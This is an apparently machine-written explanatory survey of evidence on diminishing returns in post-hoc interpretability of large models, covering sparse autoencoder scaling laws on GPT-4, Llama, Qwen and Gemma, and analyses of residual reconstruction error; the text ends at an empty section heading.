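# Is there evidence of diminishing returns in post-hoc interpretability of large models?

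## What post-hoc methods recover, and what diminishing returns would mean

Post-hoc interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network works, using tools that played no part in its training. Researchers today mainly apply it to large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each possible next token. Developers choose the architecture and the data, but nobody writes the rules the model uses to make predictions. Training produces those rules by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, and no one can read them directly from the parameters.

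The alternative is to make the model readable from the start. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call this intrinsic interpretability, in which the readable parts belong to the computation, so changing one changes the output. Post-hoc methods fit a separate explanation to the model afterwards, and that explanation can look sensible but be wrong about the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to ordinary training, which optimises only for prediction. Post-hoc methods may still succeed on a model trained this way, but nothing guarantees it.

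This would be a bigger worry if the methods got worse as models got bigger. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen with scale. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on whether it does, though much of it is about different versions of the question.

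### Activations, neurons and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers, called activations, for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they read, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can examine what each component added to it.

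Each MLP contains a wider row of hidden units, called neurons, each of which outputs a single number per token. Some neurons stand for one thing. For example, a neuron's output might be large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection.

So researchers moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Such a direction is a weighted mix of all d numbers, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along it. The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron", which they admit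 is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature have a causal effect on what the model does. Counting features therefore requires choosing a definition first.

The leading explanation for why a model mixes its features together is superposition, the hypothesis that the model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

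*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition. Two features are independent, each present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, and the model stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². This rule recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when each feature appears on 5% of inputs. No linear rule recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. A linear tool can therefore score badly on information that the model stores almost perfectly.

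Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise where features do not outnumber neurons. If the hypothesis is right, though, a layer's width is a poor guide to how many features there are to find, and nobody knows the total in advance.

### Probes and input attribution

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents grammatical number, for example, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict singular or plural from them. The subject model, the one under study, stays frozen. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov argued in *Probing Classifiers*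 (2021) that this is because the probe is trained separately and nothing ties it to the model's own predictions. He cites experiments in which probes learned to predict a property that never varied in the subject model's training data and so could not have helped with its task. Probes take little compute, however, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they have gone from diagnostic tools to safety monitors that can flag risky conversations as they happen.

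Input attribution takes one input and its output, and scores each part of the input. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Saliency maps use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change for a tiny change in each part. If a model labels a film review negative, the highest scores might fall on "dull" and "overlong", but the scores don't show how the model got from those words to the label. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage and debugging, but add that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

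### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained, without labels, on a very large sample of activations from one place in the subject model, and it learns a dictionary of directions. For any new activation, it lists the few directions present and the strength of each. The dictionary entries are called latents, and they may or may not match real features of the model. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model reads the text on which it is active and writes a description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as expected if the model used it to write words like "let's".

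A group at OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector x of d numbers and a dictionary of n latents, they are:

Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder compares x with each of the n entries and produces n coefficients, z. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of W_dec) by its coefficient and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The two b terms are learned offsets. In the loss, the left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the coefficients and multiplies the sum by a chosen weight λ, which pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with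 TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and leaves the squared error as the main training objective.

Three measurements recur in this literature. Unexplained variance is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than guessing the average. L0 is the number of latents active for one token, written k when TopK fixes it. Loss after substitution measures how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x while the model runs.

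None of these metrics measures understanding, and each can give a good score without it. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent, by having an entry for every case, and would reveal no structure. Unexplained variance also weights a direction by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that used 593 latents around one high-variance direction, while one trained with an objective based on the model's output used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

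A synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, which the same survey reports, is more worrying. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance while closely matching just 3 of the directions. (TopK matched nearly all of them when every feature was equally frequent, so the design matters a great deal.)

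Researchers often report loss after substitution as the share of loss recovered relative to replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream severely degrades the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well against this baseline.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Circuit analysis starts with a behaviour, usually defined by a set of prompts that elicit it, and looks for the circuit, meaning the components and connections that supposedly produce it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates a common procedure. The procedure starts at the output, overwrites one incoming connection, runs the model and measures how much the output changes. It keeps the connections that matter, then repeats the search from the components they lead back to. Other researchers first build a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for sparse,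 more readable substitutes, then trace influence through it on a single prompt. The resulting graphs include error nodes, which carry whatever the substitutes failed to capture.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers usually test it by intervening on the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In ablation, a researcher overwrites one component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. If it does, the component was useful, but it may be one that only represents that the sentence is in English.

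Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of that layer's own. The two prompts differ only in the landmark and share the same language, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" points to a layer that handles the landmark or the recall of its city.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether the layer is necessary for "Rome", while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Rome". A component can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if either of two components can supply the answer, removing one may have very little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from ablating a single component is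 therefore weak evidence that it was unimportant.

Researchers test a whole circuit by overwriting everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the resulting faithfulness score is sensitive to how finely the model is divided, which type of component is removed, what replaces it, which token positions are affected, whether the intervention destroys or restores the signal, and whether it targets the circuit or everything else. If two groups report different faithfulness on a small model and a large one, the first thing to check is whether they made the same choices.

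### Three curves

"Diminishing returns" means that each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before. People who apply the phrase to interpretability use it for at least three different inputs, and they do not always say which one they mean.

The tool-size curve plots error against the size of the tool for a fixed subject model, for instance unexplained variance against the number of latents n. Published curves often resemble a power law, error = a·n^(−b). Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is 0.3 and a dictionary of 1 million latents leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. Two million latents then leave 32%, and 4 million leave 26%. Halving the unexplained variance from 40% to 20% takes roughly ten times as many latents, and halving it again to 10% takes another tenfold increase.

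Each added latent reduces the error by less than the one before it, but the error on this curve still approaches zero, as it does for any smooth power law of this kind. We should expect diminishing returns on the tool-size curve from a method that works, so they are not evidence of a limit.

A limit would require an extra constant: error = a·n^(−b) + c, where c is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues found that a constant improved their fits, but Shi and colleagues caution that a fitted constant extrapolates beyond the measured sizes and does not prove that every method must stop at that error.

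A falling loss curve also doesn't guarantee that a larger dictionary has found more features. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two random clouds of points, so there were exactly two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty settings.

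The model-size curve holds the tool budget fixed and plots error against the size of the subject model. This is closer to the fear that interpretability will not keep up. Gao and colleagues report that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger subject models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. But a fixed budget is somewhat artificial, because a developer who spends a hundred times more on a model can also spend more on explaining it. How fast the tool has to grow is arguably the better question. For a model ten times larger, explanation takes fewer resources relative to model size if the autoencoder must be five times larger, and more if it must be fifty times larger. Error also need not rise with model size for every method. A linear probe could do better on a larger model if that model represents the property in a form that is easier to read.

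The effort curve plots practical benefit against research effort. It is the hardest of the three to draw because neither axis has an agreed unit. A reasonable measure of benefit is how much a method improves on the alternative that needs the fewest resources at a practical task, such as detecting deception or removing a dangerous capability. By that standard, the effort curve can flatten while the tool-size curve is still falling, if the extra accuracy doesn't improve performance on the task. The effort curve can also rise without a good account of the model's internals, since a probe that detects misuse is useful even if nobody can explain how the model came to represent misuse.

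### Share and count

Even on a single curve, the same result can look like progress or decline depending on the measure. Suppose a method explains 50 of the 100 parts in a small model and 300 of the 1,000 parts in a large one. The share explained falls from 50% to 30%, but the number explained rises sixfold, and the number unexplained rises from 50 to 700.

Which figure matters depends on the goal. The large model gives researchers six times as many mechanisms to find and edit, but it also leaves fourteen times as many places to search for a hidden behaviour, which makes it harder to rule one out.

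The same ambiguity affects claims about how much of a model a task needs. Suppose a task uses 20 of 100 parts in the small model and 50 of 1,000 in the large one. The circuit is more concentrated as a share of the model, falling from 20% to 5%, but the person tracing it has two and a half times as many parts to understand.

Both examples assume a known total. The architecture fixes the number of neurons and attention heads, but the number of features is harder to determine. Unexplained variance is only a proportion, so 20% in a small model and 20% in a large one could mean very different numbers of missing features.

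## Sparse autoencoders on the GPT-4 family

Discussions of both the tool-size curve and the model-size curve usually start with an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and on a series of increasingly large models, ending with GPT-4, that share its architecture and training setup. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

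For the GPT-4 series, "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" uses the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model, on the reasoning that a layer near the end should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. The model receives text in passages of 64 tokens, every activation vector is rescaled to the same length, and the autoencoders are trained with TopK.

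Autoencoders this large had been hard to train because many of their latents die, meaning they stop activating during training. In one test on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The researchers reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and adding a training term that makes dead latents reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Dead latents matter for any claim about diminishing returns, because extra latents look useless if most of them are dead.

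### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of various sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted one equation to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

Here L is the unexplained variance, n is the number of latents and k is the number active per token. The published constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

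The equation is simpler than it looks. For any fixed k it is a power law plus a floor, error = a·n^(−b) + c. With k = 32, ln k is 3.466, and the three numbers are:

a = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = exp(0.401) = 1.494

b = 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466 = 0.1626

c = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = exp(−1.615) = 0.199

The paper counts latents in powers of two, so its 16 million is 2^24, or nearly 17 million. Putting that size into the formula, along with one sixteen times smaller and one sixteen times larger, gives:

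| Latents | a·n^(−b) | Floor | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (1 million) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.36 |
| 2^24 (17 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.30 |
| 2^28 (268 million) | 0.064 | 0.199 | 0.26 |

Each sixteenfold increase in the number of latents multiplies the reducible part of the error by about 0.64 and does not change the irreducible part. Halving the reducible part takes about 71 times as many latents.

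Only part of this table is close to what OpenAI measured. The group lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence, so that model was not used to fit the law. The 0.30 is the law's prediction for that size, and the 0.26 is its prediction for an autoencoder sixteen times larger. The floor is even further from the measurements, since getting within one percentage point of it would take about 24 trillion latents. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need a floor, and they suggest that some of the activation may lack structure.

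Raising k helps far more than raising n. With k = 128, the same equation gives 0.28 at 1 million latents, which is better than 17 million latents achieve at k = 32, and the floor drops to 0.18. But a reader of the explanation then has four times as many latents to consider for each token. The benefit of raising k is also limited, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the model. On GPT-2 small (width 768), the law began to fail at around k = 256, where the autoencoders started to use many latents that were active much of the time.

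Training compute grows faster than the number of latents, n. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65. If the compute per token grows in proportion to n, a dictionary sixteen times larger takes about 16 × 16^0.65, or nearly 100 times, the training compute. Better designs can reduce this. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divided the dictionary among several smaller "expert" autoencoders. On GPT-2 small with k = 32, this often matched the error of an ordinary TopK autoencoder with about a tenth of the compute. At equal dictionary size it did worse, probably because several experts had to learn the same feature.

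All of OpenAI's constants describe a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) refitted the law at every layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published autoencoders. At k = 50, the exponent b was high at the input, dipped in the middle layers, and peaked about five sixths of the way through, within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI's constants give for GPT-4. The law's general form seems to hold in other models, but OpenAI may have measured at a favourable depth, and extra latents probably reduce reconstruction error less in a middle layer.

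Most layers had autoencoders in only two sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at only six of the 68 layers, so they left the floor out of the main fits, which makes the exponent look smaller than it is.

### The effect on GPT-4's predictions

Gao and colleagues tested how much GPT-4 depends on the part of its activations that their largest autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to the level of one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the more common measure, the share of loss recovered relative to zeroed activations.

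Both figures describe the same gap, but 98.2% looks much better because zeroing the activations is such a poor baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's loss is normally 2.00, rises to 12.00 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers 9.82 of the 10.00 points, or 98.2%. But loss falls very slowly as pretraining compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute could easily have a loss of 2.18.

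The compute figure is the more useful of the two, but it doesn't mean that the autoencoder found 10% of GPT-4's features. It is an average over text, so an ability that matters on very few tokens could disappear without changing the figure much. It also comes from one layer and an autoencoder that had not finished training.

Expressing the rise in loss as lost compute would also make it tricky to compare models of different sizes. Loss flattens as compute grows, so the same absolute rise in loss corresponds to more lost compute in a stronger model. The figure could therefore get worse with size even if the autoencoders raised loss by the same amount. Gao and colleagues report it only for GPT-4, so there is no trend to interpret yet.

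On GPT-2 small, the benefits of larger dictionaries went beyond lower reconstruction error. With the number of active latents fixed, the damage to the model's predictions, measured by its loss, fell smoothly as reconstruction error fell. More latents also generally gave better results on 61 classification tasks, which test whether any single latent tracks a known property such as sentiment.

### Rare features

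Each added latent reduces the error only slightly, perhaps partly because most features are rare. A latent reduces the error only on tokens where its feature is present, so learning a common feature reduces the average error more than learning a rare one.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce a power law. Suppose that all features are equally strong, that a dictionary of n latents captures the n most common, and that the i-th most common appears with probability proportional to i^(−1.16). The error from the missed features is then proportional to n^(−0.16), and this exponent is about the same as GPT-4's at k = 32. The rarest feature in a dictionary of 17 million latents would be about 25 times rarer than the rarest in a dictionary of 1 million. On this account, larger dictionaries keep finding real features, but returns diminish because each new feature appears on fewer tokens.

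*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses a model of this kind, in which every feature has its own frequency, but also considers that some features may need several dimensions, such as one whose values lie on a circle. In a toy experiment, autoencoders slightly lowered their loss by covering a circle with more and more latents. If this happens in real models, some of the improvement from larger dictionaries comes from splitting known features among more latents.

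In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. They report that rarer concepts systematically require larger dictionaries before a latent represents them. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token.

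Dead latents make these sizes misleading, though. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the problem, and OpenAI's countermeasures did reduce it on GPT-4.

Frequency seems to matter in image models too. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on an image model's activations for photographs of fish and looked for latents that matched ten labelled body parts. The more often a body part appeared, the more precisely the best latent matched it.

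A dictionary can also lack a rare feature because the feature never appeared in training. If a feature appears with probability p, its chance of being absent from U independent samples is (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being absent from 20 million samples and a 37% chance of being absent from 100 million. With a billion samples, the chance is below 0.01%.

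Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* to motivate an experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The formula is only a guide, because activations from the same text are correlated. In 96 training runs with k = 32, they varied the dictionary size, the total amount of training and the number of distinct activations, replaying activations when there were too few to reach the total. Replaying helps the autoencoder fit features already in the sample, but it can't supply missing ones.

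Explained variance rose quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens, it levelled off between 20 and 40 million distinct activations for a dictionary of 16,000 latents. A dictionary of 128,000 latents needed 160 to 320 million, so the number of activations needed grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

The amount of training data affects how to read a curve of explained variance against dictionary size. With 1.28 billion training tokens, going from 64,000 to 128,000 latents raised explained variance by 1.7 percentage points. With 128 million tokens, the gain was only 0.8 points. A researcher who saw only the second result could easily conclude that larger dictionaries had nearly stopped helping, when the larger dictionary was mostly undertrained.

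Returns still diminish with more training, however. At the largest training budget, successive doublings of the number of latents from 16,000 added 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points of explained variance. The best autoencoder explained 72.0% of the variance, and the fitted law levels off at 76.0%. That would leave 24% unexplained at k = 32, not far from the 20% for GPT-4, although the models and layers differ and both figures are extrapolations.

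### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues compared models within the GPT-4 series, with k fixed at 32, and found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for the larger models.

The worse exponent is the more troubling result, because it means larger models need more latents than smaller ones by a factor that grows as the target error gets lower. If the factor were fixed at, say, five, a developer could keep up by building dictionaries five times larger.

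It is unclear how quickly the exponent worsens with model size, because the paper shows the curves without fitting an equation for that effect. As a rough comparison, GPT-2 small has an exponent of about 0.26, so halving its reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents, against 71 times for GPT-4 at k = 32. But the two models differ in much more than size, and k may be handled differently in the two fits, so these two points are not enough to project how many latents a model larger than GPT-4 would need.

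The latents were also harder to interpret in GPT-4. Most latents in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable to the researchers, even on randomly chosen examples. In GPT-4 they found more sophisticated latents, including some that respond to the same concept in several languages, but a large fraction of the randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single meaning. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might solve this.

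### Whether a fixed k is fair

Fixing k makes the comparison clean, but it may put larger models at a disadvantage. Suppose a small model has 40 equally strong, independent features active on a typical token, and a large one has 80. A dictionary that contains every feature but can use only 32 at a time (k = 32) leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in the small model and 60% in the large one. More latents would then reduce the error only by representing combinations of features, which is inefficient and doesn't make the model easier to understand.

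Nobody knows how many features are active in GPT-4, so this is only a possible explanation for the worse exponent. There is some evidence that the right k varies with the input. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and guessed that more features are active there. They also thought that forcing every token to use the same number of latents was probably suboptimal.

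In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) let the number of active latents, k, vary with the complexity of the text. They had a language model rate the complexity of 250,000 texts, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the subject model's activations. The predicted rating set k between 20 and 320. For example, a text rated 1.2 out of 10 got 95 latents and one rated 9.6 got 294. They report lower error than fixed-k autoencoders at the same sparsity across the language models they tested. If a more complex text needs more latents, a model that represents more about the same text plausibly needs more too.

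The case for a fixed k is that it limits how much a person has to read. If a large model needs 80 latents per token for a decent explanation and a small one needs 40, the large one is harder to explain briefly. OpenAI's result is good evidence that larger models are harder in this way, but much weaker evidence that a dictionary cannot contain their features, because it doesn't distinguish features missing from the dictionary from those excluded by the limit on k.

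Comparing autoencoders without matching their sparsity is less reliable, though. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports the opposite trend across three ready-made autoencoders, with reconstruction improving from Pythia 70M to GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. But the Gemma autoencoder's activation rate was more than 100 times the Pythia autoencoder's, and the paper attributes the trend to this difference.

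### Later comparisons across model sizes

Only two studies since OpenAI's appear to use one dictionary size across several models from the same family, and each covers three models. Neither varies both dictionary size and model size, so the finding about the exponent still rests on the GPT-4 series alone.

In a side experiment, Koriagin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. With about 32,000 latents and the same amount of training, the autoencoders explained 79.6% of the variance for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 74.3% for the one with 8 billion. The unexplained part was about a quarter larger in a model nearly five times the size. This agrees with OpenAI's result in direction, though it comes from single training runs at one dictionary size.

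Yao and colleagues cover a wider range, training autoencoders with 16,384 latents on eight language models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. However, they wanted to compare autoencoder designs, and their models come from five families with different architectures and training data. They also trained only on the last token of each text, which gives about 15 activations per latent. The Llama dictionary of similar size levelled off only after more than a thousand distinct activations per latent, so any trend with model size in these results could easily come from too little training.

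The other same-family comparison is the image study by Beattie and colleagues, and it is the most interesting because it measures more than reconstruction. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta. They then checked the latents against 151 labelled classes in ordinary scenes, such as "bed" or "road", which they had not used in training. A class counts as matched here if some latent picks it out with an average precision of at least 0.3. At the final layer, the autoencoders that best matched the classes had these results:

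| Parameters in subject model | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Classes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 95 | 0.29 | 37 |
| 86 million | 90 | 0.36 | 65 |
| 303 million | 6.5 | 0.70 | 68 |

The first two rows are a nearly fair comparison because they have almost the same number of active latents. The larger model's activations were harder to reconstruct, but its dictionary matched far more classes. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well the autoencoder found familiar concepts, which it did considerably better on the larger model.

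The last row is harder to interpret because the best autoencoder for the largest model used so few latents per image patch that its error isn't comparable with the others. It matched only three more classes than the middle model's autoencoder. Beattie and colleagues show that larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct at equal sparsity, but they plot raw error, which also depends on the scale of the activations.

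Another reason for caution about applying this to language models is that the three DINOv3 models were all trained to imitate a single, larger model. Beattie and colleagues conjecture that all three therefore learned the same concepts. If so, the larger ones may represent those concepts more cleanly without containing many more of them. A larger language model trained from scratch may well learn rare features that a smaller one lacks, and a test on beds and roads would not show whether the dictionary had missed them.

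## The error that remains in Gemma's sparse autoencoders

OpenAI's scaling law predicts a floor on reconstruction error but doesn't explain it. The floor could come from the model, if part of every activation has no sparse structure and no autoencoder can reconstruct that part from a few latents. It could also come from the autoencoder, if the structure is there but the autoencoder misses it. In that case, a better design could lower the floor.

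Much of the work on this question uses Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google published for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At a few layers, its dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million latents, so researchers can study how the error changes with dictionary size without training their own autoencoders.

### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the original activation. They ran about 247,000 tokens of text through the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of the resulting activations, and tested the regressions on the rest.

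The regressions predicted the size of the error well, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance. They did worst in the first and last few layers. The tokens with the largest errors in smaller dictionaries also had the largest errors in larger ones.

The error vector itself, which has a direction as well as a size, was harder to predict. The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, and they explained less when the dictionary was larger or used more active latents.

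This pattern makes sense if some of the error consists of features that the dictionary lacks. The reconstruction leaves out their contributions, which end up in the error. Each missing feature is still a direction in the original activation, so a linear map can recover its strength from the activation and predict its contribution to the error. This part of the error should shrink as the dictionary grows and learns more features.

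Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the share of the variance in activations that neither the reconstruction nor the linear prediction captures. In the middle layers they studied most closely (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model), this error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same.

The nonlinear part of the error can stay constant while the total error falls. As an invented example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of that error. The nonlinear part is then 15% of the variance. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and a linear map predicts a quarter of that error, the nonlinear part is still 15%. At other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionary size increased, but those layers have fewer autoencoders to compare.

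The researchers then checked whether the two parts differ in kind by training a new autoencoder on each, using a dictionary for which the parts were about equal in size. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they are fairly small. Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part clearly isn't just harmless noise.

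Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. An autoencoder's encoder selects the active latents in a single step, so its selection may be poor. They replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better combination of latents for each activation, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. The search cut total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

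They had more success with information from earlier in the model. Reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The autoencoder's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because they calculate the nonlinear error partly from that reconstruction.

In one published version of its abstract, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* postulates "introduced error", which would mean that the autoencoder itself causes some of the error. But nonlinear error can also reflect something real in the model. For example, if the model stores some information along curves, a dictionary of straight directions will miss part of it in a way that no linear map can predict.

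### Straight directions on a curved surface

Zaher and colleagues argue that the shape of the activations explains much of the error. Suppose the activations lie on the surface of a globe. The surface has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers specify any position on it, even though the globe sits in three-dimensional space. A few straight directions can only reach points on a flat sheet. A flat card held against the globe touches it at one point, and the gap grows with the square of the distance from that point, faster if the globe is more sharply curved.

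A larger dictionary provides more flat sheets, so each one covers a smaller patch of the surface. But the number of patches needed grows quickly with the intrinsic dimension. Halving the width of every patch takes twice as many patches on a line, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. This picture is crude because one latent can help cover many patches, but it shows why intrinsic dimension might determine how quickly the error falls, and why curvature might determine how much error is left.

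Zaher and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension and curvature at all 68 layers of the two Gemma models. For intrinsic dimension, they compared the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances tend to be more similar when the dimension is higher. For curvature, they fitted one flat patch to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, because the wider patch fits worse if the surface is curved.

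They then tested whether these measurements predict the scaling exponent at each layer. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Layers with higher curvature had lower exponents. A relationship fitted to one model predicted the other model's exponents almost as well as a relationship fitted to that other model.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because both geometry and the exponent change smoothly from layer to layer. A flexible curve based only on a layer's depth fitted the exponents even better. So the researchers held out whole blocks of adjacent layers, removed the neighbouring layers from the training data, and predicted the exponents for the held-out layers. In this test, intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model.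 The best formula based on depth explained 18% in the 9B model, and in the 2B model every such formula did worse than guessing the average.

This is good evidence that a layer's geometry contains information that its position does not, but weaker evidence that curvature causes the error. If each activation combined a few of many straight features, the activations would lie on many flat pieces that meet at angles. A flat patch would fit a neighbourhood covering several of these pieces badly, just as it would fit a curved surface badly, so the curvature measure could partly reflect how many different features are present.

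Curvature also seems to affect the exponent mainly through the floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at three layers of the 2B model. When they left the floor out of the equation, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose across these layers. When they included it, the exponent stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. Extra latents therefore reduced the reducible error about equally fast in these layers, but the error that remained differed.

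In both models, the estimated floors were higher at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. But the comparison covers only three layers per model. If the floors were ordered at random, they would match the order of curvature in both models one time in 36, so Zaher and colleagues reasonably call the evidence suggestive.

### The synthetic surfaces

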